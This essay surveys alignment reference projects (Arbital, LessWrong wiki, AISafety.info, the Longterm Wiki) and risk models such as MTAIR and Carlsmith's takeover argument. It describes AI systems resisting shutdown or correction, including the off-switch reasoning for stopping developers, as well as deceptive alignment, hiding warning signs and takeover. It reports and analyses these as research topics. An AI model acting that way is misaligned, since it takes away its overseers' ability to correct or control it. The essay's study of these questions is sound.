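LessWrong's decision to leave paths behind is understandable, since there was never much evidence that they helped. Many people loved the Bayes guide, but Andreev couldn't tell whether they liked the format or just Yudkowsky's writing. A commenter on emmab's post estimated, without giving data, that the special features made the text at most about 30 percent more valuable than it would have been elsewhere. People took the trouble to copy the text twice, but mostly left out the paths.

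### What became of the alignment pages

The clearest example of an Arbital page used in later research is "Problem of fully updated deference". The page discusses a proposal to make an AI accept being switched off by leaving it uncertain about what it ought to value. The AI would then let people stop it because it would believe they know something about its goals that it doesn't.

Suppose an AI thinks an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, and that its developers know which. If it acts without asking, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the developers stop the bad action, it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6, so it has a reason to leave the off switch alone. It loses this reason once it has learned everything the developers could tell it. It may still be uncertain, but asking them would no longer help, and if it thinks they sometimes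 press the switch by mistake, it has a reason to stop them.

*Human Control* (2023), a paper on how to define and achieve human control of AI systems, cites the page. So does *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which studies when an AI would let a person switch it off if the two have different information. Both papers list the author as "Arbital" rather than Yudkowsky. For corrigibility in general, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* instead cites an earlier article by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues. Researchers seem willing to cite a wiki page when it has the standard version of an argument, but they may prefer a paper when one exists.

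These citations don't show that the page reached people far from the forums. *Human Control* thanks Soares and Rohin Shah for their comments, so its authors were already in touch with people who knew this work. Still, the researchers who cited the page consulted it in February 2023 and August 2024, when the site was barely working, which suggests they had no better source for the argument.

Other ideas survived under different names. Arbital has a page on a "context disaster", in which an AI behaves well in training but badly when it is more capable or in a new situation. When LessWrong's editors recommended the page in 2025, they explained that people would now call this misgeneralisation. The idea is now a standard worry in alignment research, but hardly anyone would find Arbital's page by searching for the modern word. Researchers could also have noticed the problem independently in trained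 models, so the resemblance does not prove that Arbital influenced them.

The term "pivotal act" spread more widely. On Arbital it means an action that makes a large positive difference to the very distant future, such as a decisive change in who can build dangerous AI. *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* describes it as one of the ideas that people misunderstand, which implies that the term has spread beyond the page that defines it. The same post lists instrumental convergence among the site's well-known ideas. This is the idea that very different goals give an AI similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. It was in circulation before Arbital, so its later popularity is little evidence of the wiki's influence.

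The same editors thought most of the pages deserved more readers. They chose 38 entries, arranged them in two tiers and paid test readers to check the selection. The result is one fixed reading list for everyone, much like the blog sequences that Yudkowsky had designed Arbital to improve on. One of LessWrong's curators found that the pages clarified even familiar ideas. In a 2018 comment on Andreev's account, another reader had rated the alignment pages above *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, for giving people a concrete understanding.

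A LessWrong editor curated that account, which has also been useful to people planning other projects. Later posts and comments link to it 25 times. They include an outside evaluation of the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki and a proposal for a "Mathopedia" that would explain mathematics in several ways.

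## Wikis and question-and-answer sites after Arbital

Arbital's pages are now part of LessWrong's wiki, which has a simpler design. Most of the wiki's pages exist to label a group of posts, and the explanation at the top can be as short as a sentence. Two other sites have tried to explain alignment since Arbital closed. AISafety.info answers questions, mainly from newcomers. The Longterm Wiki, which the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) launched in 2025, has hundreds of articles written by language models.

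| | LessWrong wiki | AISafety.info | Longterm Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical page | A definition and a list of posts | An answer to one question | An article with ratings |
| Who writes | Any user | Volunteers and paid fellows | Language models |
| Who checks | Other users and the LessWrong team | Other editors, then a reviewer | Mostly software |
| Size | Over 500 pages from an older wiki alone | 280 answers in October 2023 | 676 pages in mid-2026 |
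| State in 2026 | Running, with few changes to the text | Skeleton crew, asking for money | Not actively maintained since May |

### LessWrong's tag pages

The team introduced tags to give posts a longer life, according to LessWrong's *Tagging FAQ*. Any user can attach a tag to a post, which counts as a vote that the tag is relevant. Other users can vote for or against its relevance, and the post stays on the tag's page as long as the total is positive. By default, the page sorts posts by relevance votes rather than karma.

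Anyone can also create tags and edit their descriptions. A new tag should cover at least three good posts, preferably by more than one author. The LessWrong team reviews new tags and has the final say in disputes. Every page starts as a "stub", and only moderators can raise its grade to C, B or A.

A tag is useful for finding posts even without a proper description, so people have a reason to create a page before anybody has much to write on it. In the comments on *skunnavakkam's Shortform*, a LessWrong user's page of brief posts, Garrett Baker complained that most tags are stubs and not very useful to link to. Baker also thought it strange to use one system for both tags and a wiki, since a label such as "Meetups & Local Communities" is unlikely to become a good encyclopedia article. Oliver Habryka replied that Wikipedia has lots of pages about itself too.

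Habryka wrote in *Multiuser wiki*, part of his exchange with Gwern, that reference pages get regular updates and so become stable references for a concept, whereas a post usually reflects the time it was written. Few of LessWrong's tag pages meet this standard. In May 2026, even the page for *Lightcone Infrastructure*, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, had not been edited since November 2021. Its three sentences were still true, but readers had to look at the post titles below them to learn that Lightcone had since opened a campus.

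### The page on corrigibility

LessWrong's *Corrigibility* page has a much longer text, most of it from Arbital, and it explains the basic problem well. One passage is about whether uncertainty about its goal would be enough to make an AI accept correction. In its example, an AI wants to make people happy and has concluded that either a certain opiate or a certain stimulant makes them happiest. It starts giving people the opiate, and when they resist, it concludes that the stimulant must be right and switches drugs. It still won't let anyone turn it off, because neither hypothesis allows for drugging people being a mistake.

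Other passages are notes for an unfinished page. In March 2026 the section on utility indifference, a way to stop an AI from caring whether somebody presses its off switch, still contained the instruction "explain utility indifference". Three other sections are marked as belonging under a different topic. The text also describes utility indifference as an area of active research, as it presumably did on Arbital about ten years earlier.

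The list of posts below the text was much more current and ran to 18 March 2026. It included proposals that the text doesn't mention, such as Elliott Thornley's 2024 idea of giving an AI incomplete preferences, so that it lacks a preference between certain outcomes. Max Harms's 2024 plan to make corrigibility an AI's only goal was tenth, and his later post about serious flaws in that plan was 29th. Someone who started at the top could easily read the plan and stop before reaching the later post.

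The order was also odd compared with karma. The first post had 33 karma, while one with 200 was sixteenth, just below a post with 9. Relevance votes are supposed to keep popular posts from crowding out the ones that are about the subject, so some difference from karma is a good sign. But a newcomer can't tell whether a post is first because many people thought it essential or because a few happened to vote.

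The import from Arbital also seems to have removed a useful definition of corrigibility. An earlier LessWrong text, still visible in one copy on the AI Alignment Forum, gave two meanings of the term. In the narrower one, an AI doesn't resist when people try to shut it down or change it. Paul Christiano's broader one describes an AI that actively helps people notice their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. The current text leaves out Christiano's definition, although his post is fourth on the list. Readers who know only the narrower meaning may misunderstand authors who use the broader one.

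According to the edit history on the AI Alignment Forum's *Corrigibility* page, the user Dakara added 184 characters to the older LessWrong text in December 2024. Seven weeks later, just before the team announced the import, RobertM marked that text as deleted. Two other users then made five small edits to the Arbital version, the largest adding 119 characters. By October 2026, the AI Alignment Forum copy was much the same except for one longer sentence about what it would mean for an AI to be corrigible in every respect.

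People may have made few edits partly because the team set a higher bar for changing the imported pages, as it explained in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. This protects Yudkowsky's explanations from careless editors but also discourages people from finishing his notes.

In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalled a public argument with a critic who had complained that alignment researchers would be alarmed whether or not an AI resisted attempts to change its values. Alexander had replied with a link to the 2015 wiki entry on corrigibility, to show that researchers had been worried about such resistance for almost a decade. He later thought this had been more a way to win the point than to convince anyone, and he wrote a new explanation.

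The Effective Altruism Forum built a wiki on LessWrong's design, in which every article is also a tag. The *Effective Altruism Wiki FAQ* credits LessWrong with this "clever innovation". Anyone with a forum account can edit the articles, and moderators review new ones.

### Answers from volunteers and paid writers

Robert Miles, who recorded the Alignment Newsletter as a podcast, started AISafety.info, also known as Stampy. Its organisers wanted one link they could send to almost anybody, including newcomers, people with objections and aspiring researchers.

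*AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* (2023) explains why AISafety.info uses a question-and-answer format. Lists of frequently asked questions are usually either too long for readers to find their question or too short to include it. AISafety.info shows a few questions at first, and opening one brings up related questions. Readers can also search by meaning instead of exact words, and ask the editors for an answer if none exists. Like Arbital, the site lets readers take different routes through the material, but they choose each step themselves, so its writers don't have to record what every page requires and teaches.

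Contributors drafted answers in shared documents and asked for comments on Discord, a chat service. Anyone could suggest changes. When a writer thought an answer was ready, they asked a reviewer to decide whether it could go on the site. People who did good work could earn permission to edit everything. They could also award one another "stamps" for helpful feedback, which the organisers used when choosing whom to pay. This gave writers some of the quick response that Qiaochu Yuan had missed on Arbital.

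The first fellowship, in 2023, offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing. A second ran from July to October. *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* also invited volunteers to a weekend of writing in June with Apart Research. In its guide to the event, AISafety.info told them to choose a question from a short list or search for one already in the system. They had to release their answers under a permissive licence so that other projects could reuse the text.

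By October the site had 280 live answers and hundreds of drafts, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* (2023). Eight months earlier, the organisers had described their material as "seed content". Two funders had given about $100,000 between them for the fellowships, or roughly $360 for each live answer. This is only a rough guide to the price of having several people write and check a short explanation, because volunteers had written some of the answers before the fellowships, and the paid writers also improved old text and produced drafts.

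AISafety.info had about 20,000 visitors a month in 2023, before the organisers had made much effort to promote it. Arbital had at most 200 readers a day at its height, or no more than about 6,000 different people a month. In a funding application from 2023, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, the AISafety.info team planned a bigger launch with a video for Miles's large YouTube audience and reported partnerships with other outreach groups. There seems to be no record of how many visitors found the answer they were looking for or went on to work on AI safety.

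### A chatbot and an appeal for money

In December 2023, *AI Safety Chatbot* (markov, 2023) announced a prototype chatbot for less common questions that the team's written answers might not cover. The software searches a curated collection of writing on alignment for relevant passages, has a language model summarise them, and shows the summary with links to the sources. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and advises readers to check the links when in doubt.

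An editor has to notice that a written answer is out of date and revise it, whereas the chatbot can use a new paper as soon as someone adds it to the collection. But nobody reviews the chatbot's summaries before visitors read them, and the site is mainly intended for beginners, who are the least able to tell when a confidently worded summary misrepresents its source.

AISafety.info later ran short of money. In an undated appeal, *Keep Stampy Alive*, the team wrote that the project was "about to die". It had cut its spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was asking for $40,000, which it expected to last three or four months at close to its usual rate. The project had raised $375 from five supporters by February 2026 and $395 by May, which would cover about two days at the reduced rate.

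The team promised to finish a video with Miles and a chatbot that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would be happy with. With more money, it wanted to make short videos, translate articles, run outreach events and write more articles. It didn't ask for money to keep the existing answers up to date. New projects may appeal more to donors, but without that funding, the most carefully reviewed part of the site would depend on whatever time people had left over.

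### A wiki written by language models

Ozzie Gooen, the head of QURI, used language models to write all of the Longterm Wiki, relying heavily on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A basic page cost about $3 to $6, and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. An AISafety.info answer cost roughly 60 to 120 times as much as a basic page, not counting Gooen's time.

The wiki was meant to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where the next dollar or hour of research should go. According to Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki*, it had about 550 pages at the time of writing, about 80 of them analytical models with diagrams of causes and effects. Language models had supplied many of the percentages and grades, and Gooen warned readers that any without a citation might well be Claude's guess. He also suggested that people ask their own language model to go through the site for them, which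 would give them one model's summary of another's summary.

Each article gets marks out of 10 for focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, concreteness and actionability (whether it could help readers make different decisions). A mark of seven is meant to be exceptional. Software combines the marks into a quality score out of 100, which contributors must not set by hand. The page on deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training while pursuing other goals, scored 75.

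None of the six marks is for accuracy, though the mark for rigour covers the quality of the evidence. The wiki also has more than 20 automatic checks, but the ones its documentation describes look for problems like broken links, badly formatted dollar signs and faulty diagrams, and wouldn't catch a false sentence about a researcher's views. A fluent, well-organised article could score highly despite serious mistakes, and there seems to be no independent test of how often this happened.

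Some of the site's underlying material was thin. For example, the structured record in Longterm Wiki's *Corrigibility* gives the goal as "AI allows human correction" and the status as active research, but it lists no sources and has no entries under "canonical facts". It links to LessWrong's page and to the AISafety.info answer "What is corrigibility?". LessWrong's text is unfinished but far more informative than this record, and its list of posts lets readers see who disagrees with whom.

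### Pages due for an update

Gooen's system gave every page an update schedule, which neither of the other sites seems to have. Pages on laws and companies were mostly due weekly, those on many research topics every three or six weeks, and the one on agent foundations once a quarter. A table from February 2026 on the Longterm Wiki ranks pages by how urgently they need attention. The figures fit a simple formula:

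$$\text{priority}=\frac{\text{days since last update}}{\text{days between planned updates}}\times\frac{\text{page's score}}{100}$$

The score here apparently measures importance, since it differs from the quality scores elsewhere on the site. A page on companies' responses to AI safety scored 78 and was due for an update every week, but it was last updated 16 days earlier, so its priority was 16/7 × 0.78, or about 1.8. The page on Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had gone 51 days without an update but scored only 23, so it ranked slightly lower.

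This is a sensible way to decide what to update first, but the wiki was already falling behind. More than 60 pages were overdue, including those on the EU AI Act and Google DeepMind. Most of the last updates had come in two batches, about two weeks and about seven weeks earlier, so an update might mean only that software had processed a page along with many others, not that someone had found out what was new.

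At least four titles appeared twice in the table, including "Mechanistic Interpretability" and "Responsible Scaling Policies", with a separate score for each entry. A person who needs several days to write a page will probably check first whether it already exists. Duplicates are easy to produce when a page costs only a few dollars, and both copies then need updating.

By mid-2026 the wiki had grown to 676 pages and carried a notice that it had not been actively maintained since May. Foresight Institute's profile *Ozzie Gooen* had called it his main current project that same year. Gooen had planned a larger announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum but doesn't seem to have posted one before he left QURI.

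Gooen (2026) explained his departure in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, published in June. He had done most of the work himself for the past year. He felt constrained by how much computing QURI could afford, had grown more worried that advanced AI would arrive soon, and had accepted a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI would have no full-time employees, but it had enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance.

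He listed three tools that QURI would keep running and two that it would close, and the wiki was in neither list. His reasons are about the organisation as a whole, so they don't establish why work on the wiki had stopped a month earlier. Computing costs may have mattered more for the wiki, which models wrote, than for QURI's older software, which he described as cheap and fairly simple to run. The wiki also depended on him, and he was about to start a different job.

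### What cheap drafting leaves to people

If each of the 676 pages needed an update every six weeks on average, about 113 pages would need one each week. If an update cost as much as a new basic page, the models would cost between $340 and $680 a week, or at most about $35,000 a year. A small organisation might be able to raise that. But if a person spent half an hour checking each update, that would take 56 hours a week, which is more than a full-time job even before anyone corrected a mistake.

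Gooen seems to have skipped much of the checking. Skipping it would have made the wiki easy to maintain, but readers would have had to do the checking themselves. That doesn't suit a funder who came to the site to save time, especially if it isn't clear which percentages are guesses.

The Longterm Wiki is only one case, and Gooen stopped within about a year, so it can't show whether automated upkeep could work. A better system might compare each page with new papers, ask a person about only the important changes and leave the rest alone. The wiki does show that one person can now produce a reference work larger than AISafety.info for a few thousand dollars in model costs. At $3 to $6 each, 676 basic pages would cost about $2,000 to $4,000.

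There is little sign that anyone used the wiki. No grantmaker or researcher seems to have said publicly that a page changed a decision, though people who followed Gooen's advice to read it through another model would have left few links to it. The wiki's documentation includes a page of lessons from Arbital and Stampy, so Gooen did study the earlier attempts.

Wikis also differ in how quickly they go out of date. LessWrong's explanation of why an uncertain AI might still resist correction has needed almost no upkeep, because the argument doesn't depend on current events. The Longterm Wiki had pages on lawsuits, bills and a comparison of AI companies in 2026, many of which were meant to be updated weekly. By early December, they had not been updated for about half a year.

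## The MTAIR model of AI risk arguments

Researchers who disagree about AI risk usually disagree about several arguments at once, and changing their minds about one would affect their views on the others. In August 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, who was then writing the Alignment Newsletter, published a diagram of these connections. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019) describes it as a map of key and controversial hypotheses and how they relate to each other. Two years later a larger group began to publish a much more detailed version as part of a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR). The group also hoped to turn the map into software that could calculate the probability of a catastrophe.

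### The 2019 map

Each hypothesis on the map is a question, such as whether the first AI to match people at nearly all economically useful mental work will act like a single agent pursuing goals. Arrows lead from each question's possible answers to risks, research approaches and other hypotheses.

Cottier and Shah thought the question about agents was a strong crux. People who answer yes have more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to a proof of safety before anyone runs it. People who answer no can more easily accept a plan to fix problems as they appear. Those fixes take time, so the plan also depends on whether AI's abilities will grow gradually or suddenly.

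The map covered only part of the field. Cottier and Shah left out premises that hardly anyone in AI safety disputed, such as the claim that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal. This kept the diagram smaller, but an outsider who rejects that claim wouldn't find that disagreement on the map. They warned that the arrows represented evidence and loose relations, not logical implications. An arrow might still prompt questions that a vague sentence in an essay would not. One reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to people losing out economically, when the explanation seemed to be about a failure to give the AI the right goal.

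### Nodes, modules and arrows

The MTAIR team used Analytica, a program for drawing and running decision models. In the diagrams, an oval or rounded box is usually a variable, such as a disputed hypothesis. A box with a thick border is a module, which opens to show a smaller model. Small squares apply AND, OR or NOT to claims.

An arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should affect one's estimate of the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second. For instance, a module on analogies with things like human evolution feeds into the debate about how quickly AI will improve. Someone who thinks that small changes to the brain made people far more capable than other apes has a reason to expect sudden jumps in AI too.

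At the top level, the model runs from left to right in roughly four stages:

1. The inputs are progress in hardware, AI research and neuroscience, the race to build advanced AI, and the analogies.
2. These inform estimates of how and when people will build high-level machine intelligence, how fast its abilities will then grow (the "takeoff"), and whether training will produce mesa-optimisers, models with goals of their own.
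3. Developers may manage to align the system in advance, or they may correct it as they go. Different kinds of safety research affect the chances of each.
4. If both fail, one AI or a coalition may gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and cause a catastrophe. Alternatively, people may lose control gradually, without any single takeover.

The team gave an example of how one disagreement can affect others. Whether advanced AI will be agent-like influences whether it would try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed partly determines how fast takeoff could be, which affects the probability of catastrophe. Arbital had let readers record a probability for a single claim, but in a finished MTAIR model, changing one probability would also have updated every conclusion that depended on it.

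### A constructed example

The following model is invented for illustration and is far smaller than MTAIR's. In it, a catastrophe happens if developers fail to align an AI in advance AND nobody corrects it in time. Nobody corrects it in time if the takeoff is too fast for people to react OR people miss the warning signs. Two experts each give probabilities for the three basic claims, and the model calculates the rest.

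| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fail to align the AI in advance | 80% | 20% |
| The takeoff is too fast for people to react | 70% | 10% |
| People miss the warning signs | 80% | 70% |
| Nobody corrects the AI in time (OR) | 94% | 73% |
| Catastrophe (AND) | 75% | 15% |

If the three claims are independent, the calculation for Expert B is

$$P(\text{no correction})=1-(1-0.1)\times(1-0.7)=0.73$$

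$$P(\text{catastrophe})=0.2\times0.73\approx0.15$$

The experts are 60 points apart on both alignment and takeoff, but the dispute about alignment matters much more to B's estimate of catastrophe. Adopting A's view of alignment would raise that estimate from 15 to 58 percent, while adopting A's view of takeoff would raise it only to 18 percent, because B already expects people to miss the warning signs. Two people who had argued about takeoff for years could learn from this comparison that they should have been discussing alignment instead.

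The result is much less reliable as a forecast. Before rounding, B's answer is 14.6 percent, which is far more precise than B's knowledge justifies. If each of B's three inputs could be off by ten points either way, the true product could be anywhere from 6 to 25 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the claims are unrelated. But a misaligned AI might hide the warning signs, so people would miss them most often when the danger was real. If B thinks there is a 95 percent chance that nobody would correct an AI that really was misaligned, B's estimate of catastrophe should be 19 percent. Without any assumption about how the claims are related, B's three inputs are compatible with any answer from 0 to 20 percent, and A's with any from 60 to 80. These ranges don't overlap, so the experts clearly still disagree, but B's inputs alone can't justify a figure of 15 percent.

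A modeller can add arrows for such connections, but then the experts have to answer more questions. A yes-or-no node with three other yes-or-no nodes leading into it needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of their answers. MTAIR had many modules, each with its own nodes, so an expert would have needed a very long time to estimate every probability.

### Eight posts and a summary report

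The team presented a preliminary version in eight posts, which Davidmanheim (2021) collected from 28 July as the sequence *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*. Davidmanheim is the forum name of David Manheim, who led the project with Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander. The first post was an introduction, and the next six covered analogies, paths to advanced AI, takeoff, mesa-optimisers, safety research and failures. The last covered elicitation, the process of getting estimates from experts.

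The team wanted criticism, and said it was especially interested in views or cruxes that the model left out. On the Alignment Forum, the eight posts got between 17 and 35 karma each and 26 comments in total. Four got no comments, including the post on elicitation, which the team had most wanted people to discuss.

The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), followed in June. It covers the same subjects and describes a first software version that can take probability estimates. In a comment on one of the 2021 posts, Englander said the team had built a dashboard where people could enter their own estimates and see the updated results, but had not yet done much of the quantitative work or any formal elicitation. The team produced a detailed map of the arguments, but the full model with experts' estimates never appeared.

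### Sorting cards before asking for numbers

The team planned to find out what experts meant by their terms before asking for probabilities, because an expert's date for high-level machine intelligence is little use if other experts mean something else by the term or reject the concept. The team chose pile sorting, a method from sociology and anthropology. An expert receives cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in any way that seems useful and talks through the choices. The expert can add missing terms, or copy a card that belongs in two groups. An interviewer asks what connects the cards in each group and whether other people would agree.

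The team hoped to compare the results to find where experts understood the field differently. Manheim, Ross Gruetzemacher and Julie Marble were developing the methods, which the team had tested only on its own members as of 2021. It also hadn't found a clear way to present the results, except in long written discussions.

Choosing the experts was another problem. Safety researchers disagreed about what a mesa-optimiser was, so their forecasts of whether one would emerge wouldn't all be about the same thing. People who weren't already worried about mesa-optimisers would mostly be unable to answer, and leaving them out would bias the result. The leading researchers also had the least time. Someone who is good at thinking up useful concepts may be bad at forecasting, so the team considered combining specialists with generalist forecasters.

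The team also wanted the model to include doubts about the modelling, such as whether anyone can forecast so far ahead and whether the model's structure was right, but hadn't settled on the mathematics for this. The team asked whether the map might be more valuable than any numbers, and the map ended up being most of what they produced.

### One argument with numbers

Two years after the posts, Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023), in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, presented a working quantitative model as part of MTAIR. They based it on a report by Joe Carlsmith instead of trying to put numbers on the whole map. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, and a catastrophe needs all of them:

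- People become able to build AI systems that can plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform people at important tasks.
- People have strong incentives to build them.
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in harmful ways than ones that do but still look useful.
- Some of the harmful systems get loose in the world and do great damage.
- People fail to stop them from taking over.
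- The takeover destroys most of humanity's potential.

Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and multiplying them gives the probability of catastrophe. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5 percent. Open Philanthropy had already asked other researchers to review the report and give their own estimates, so Martin and colleagues could use those without collecting any themselves. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15 percent.

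The model has no results for a few reviewers because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem. The median therefore leaves out some of the people who disagree most deeply. It is also hard to reconcile with a curve in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, fitted to the reviewers' answers, which implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1 percent. The two figures give very different impressions of expert opinion, though they may come from different selections of reviewers.

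The most useful part of the work shows how uncertainty can mislead in this kind of calculation. When the modellers replaced each of Carlsmith's estimates with a range of possible values, the median risk fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent. Being less sure made the world look safer, but it makes catastrophe look more likely if one assumes that catastrophe is the default and that people must solve six problems to avoid it.

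Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe needs two steps, each with a 50 percent chance, so the product is 25 percent. Now suppose that the right estimate for each step is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Their median is 9 percent, but their average is still 25 percent. The average matters for most decisions, so the lower median does not mean that the risk is lower.

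The average stays the same only if the two estimates are independent. In general, for two uncertain estimates *x* and *y*,

$$E[xy]=E[x]\,E[y]+\operatorname{cov}(x,y)$$

where *E* is the average and the last term measures how far the two rise and fall together. If both steps in the example are at 10 percent or both are at 90, the average product is 41 percent instead of 25. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the covariances in Carlsmith's argument are probably not zero, but their model leaves them out. They cleared up one misleading effect of uncertainty, but the assumption of independence could change the answer by just as much.

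Users can also enter their own estimates and choose how much weight to give Carlsmith's steps compared with broader considerations, such as how often people have wrongly predicted disaster. Participants in a workshop on the model suggested equal weights, which would have given the broader considerations more influence than the default did. They also criticised the structure of the steps, which users can't fix by changing their estimates. The third step doesn't rule out other systems that are aligned and could help with defence, so anyone estimating the later steps has to average over very different scenarios. The fourth uses a trillion dollars of damage as a milestone, but an AI that took over by quiet manipulation might not do that much damage first.

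### Money, software and an unexplained end

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where Englander worked, funded MTAIR for one year. The original team had seven members from the laboratory, and nine people from elsewhere volunteered. Later funding went mostly to individuals. Englander had a grant from another Johns Hopkins institute, the Future of Humanity Institute paid Eth, and the Long-Term Future Fund supported the others. The fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists $80,000 for Manheim to study the structure of risks from AI, apparently for MTAIR.

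Analytica made the work harder to share. In 2021 the free version ran only on Windows and could edit only small models, so anyone who wanted to change the full model needed an expensive licence. Englander found the web version clunky and buggy. By 2023 the software had improved, and anyone with a suitable browser could run the Carlsmith model and change its inputs. But the model had about 150 objects, still over the free edition's limit of 101.

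The 2023 model seems to have been the project's last output. The team doesn't appear to have announced that the project was over or said why. In 2021 Englander said the team could use more money or interns, because nobody had time to look properly into several parts of the model. Lack of time may well explain why the quantitative phase never got far, but it doesn't explain why the team stopped altogether. The licence doesn't explain that either, since the team itself could use the software.

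### Meyer's automated version

The clearest example of later work building on MTAIR is Meyer's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*. Meyer set out to have language models do what the MTAIR team had done by hand, and called the system AMTAIR. In the *Preface*, he credits Manheim, Englander and their colleagues with "both inspiration and a benchmark".

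In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the thesis's second chapter, Meyer estimates that turning one argument into a model by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert time. He adds that the finished models were hard to update and that each represented only one worldview. The last criticism fits the Carlsmith model better than the original map, which the team designed to show where people disagreed. Meyer also says the team collected probabilities in structured interviews with experts, which doesn't match the team's own account.

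AMTAIR first uses a language model to read a text and list its claims in an outline, with each cause indented under its effect. The software then works out which probabilities the outline requires, and a language model looks for them in the text. The result is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node has a probability for every combination of states of the nodes that lead into it. Meyer reports that this reduces weeks of work to minutes.

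Checking the output is harder, because there is no one correct version to compare it with. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, points out that reasonable experts can disagree about an argument's basic structure as well as its details. Meyer compared the software's version of Carlsmith's argument with MTAIR's, and also used independent manual extractions as a check. *Bucknall Case Study* describes one of these, from a 2022 paper on how current and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Meyer calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary.

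Carlsmith's report is also unusually easy to use with this method because it numbers its steps and gives a probability for each. Most forum posts do neither, so the software would have to guess what their authors believed. Even a clear source can be miscopied. The six probabilities that *Context and Theoretical Foundations* gives for Carlsmith's argument multiply to 6.4 percent, not the 5 percent stated below them.

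AMTAIR could make it easy to turn a written argument into a diagram, but it can't show whether two experts mean the same thing by "agent", which the MTAIR team had wanted to learn from its card sorts.

### Detailed models against direct estimates

In 2026 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, presented nine probabilistic models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. SaferAI was inspired by nuclear safety and doesn't mention MTAIR in its introduction to the work, so the resemblance between the two projects isn't evidence that one drew on the other. But SaferAI did get experts to supply numbers, which MTAIR never managed to do.

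SaferAI's subject is much narrower. In simplified form, each model calculates

$$\text{annual damage}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts per attacker}\times\text{chance of success}\times\text{damage per success}$$

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving between its computers. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how these numbers would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a certain difficulty. They answered, discussed their disagreements and answered again. Estimating a single scenario this way took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so SaferAI used language models for the others. In the scenario where it could compare the two, the language models' probabilities roughly matched the experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were lower.

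Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that all this detail improved the forecast. In the comments on SaferAI's announcement, he suggested telling the experts everything known about an AI model and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year. He thought people learned little from the multiplication and that it left out some large effects. For example, if attacks became very profitable, there would be many more of them, but heavy losses would also make companies improve their defences. SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and defences as fixed.

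SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. It cited a textbook on elicitation, but admitted that the studies behind it were old and might not apply. If experts gave only a total, each might be imagining a different kind of attack. A detailed model can also show where the risk comes from, so that defenders know which stage to work on. But SaferAI conceded that combining the narrow answers might lose any accuracy they had gained.

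Roger didn't accept easier agreement as an advantage. He argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the overall answer, they must disagree about how to combine the narrow answers, and a model chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a forecasting tournament that gives his point some support. Skilled generalist forecasters and AI specialists agreed on many quantitative predictions about AI but still disagreed about the risk of catastrophe after discussing it.

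Martin and colleagues gave a more encouraging example. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After modellers helped them discuss specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on one plan, and California passed a law based on it. But they were choosing among a few options for existing platforms, while people who disagree about AI risk often don't agree on what the options are.

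Roger has the better argument about overall estimates, at least until someone tests SaferAI's models against real losses, because an expert who estimates the total directly can allow for changing defences that a fixed formula leaves out. SaferAI has the better argument about finding why experts disagree. In the constructed example above, direct estimates of 75 and 15 percent would have shown that the two experts disagreed, but not that alignment mattered much more to their disagreement than takeoff. Roger also wanted experts to explain their estimates, perhaps with their own models, and to treat data on narrow questions as evidence rather than as the answer.

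For cyberattacks, an experiment could settle much of this. The same experts could give a direct estimate before seeing the model's result, and a few years of incident data would show which was closer. SaferAI plans to compare its models with real incidents. Nobody could do the same for MTAIR's main output, the probability of a catastrophe that would happen at most once.

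## Databases, datasets and search tools for alignment papers

Academic search engines such as Google Scholar depend heavily on formal citations to rank papers and lead readers from one paper to the later ones that cite it. Forum posts don't collect citations on Google Scholar. This is a large gap because, according to *Unintentional AI safety research*, about half of the people Thibodeau and colleagues surveyed in 2022 regarded the Alignment Forum as their main platform for sharing research.

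Even work with a formal copy can be hard to find. One group of interpretability researchers publishes on its own website, Transformer Circuits, and most of its papers are also on the preprint server arXiv. The arXiv copies have almost no citations, so a former member of the group missed them when looking through a database of safety papers in 2026.

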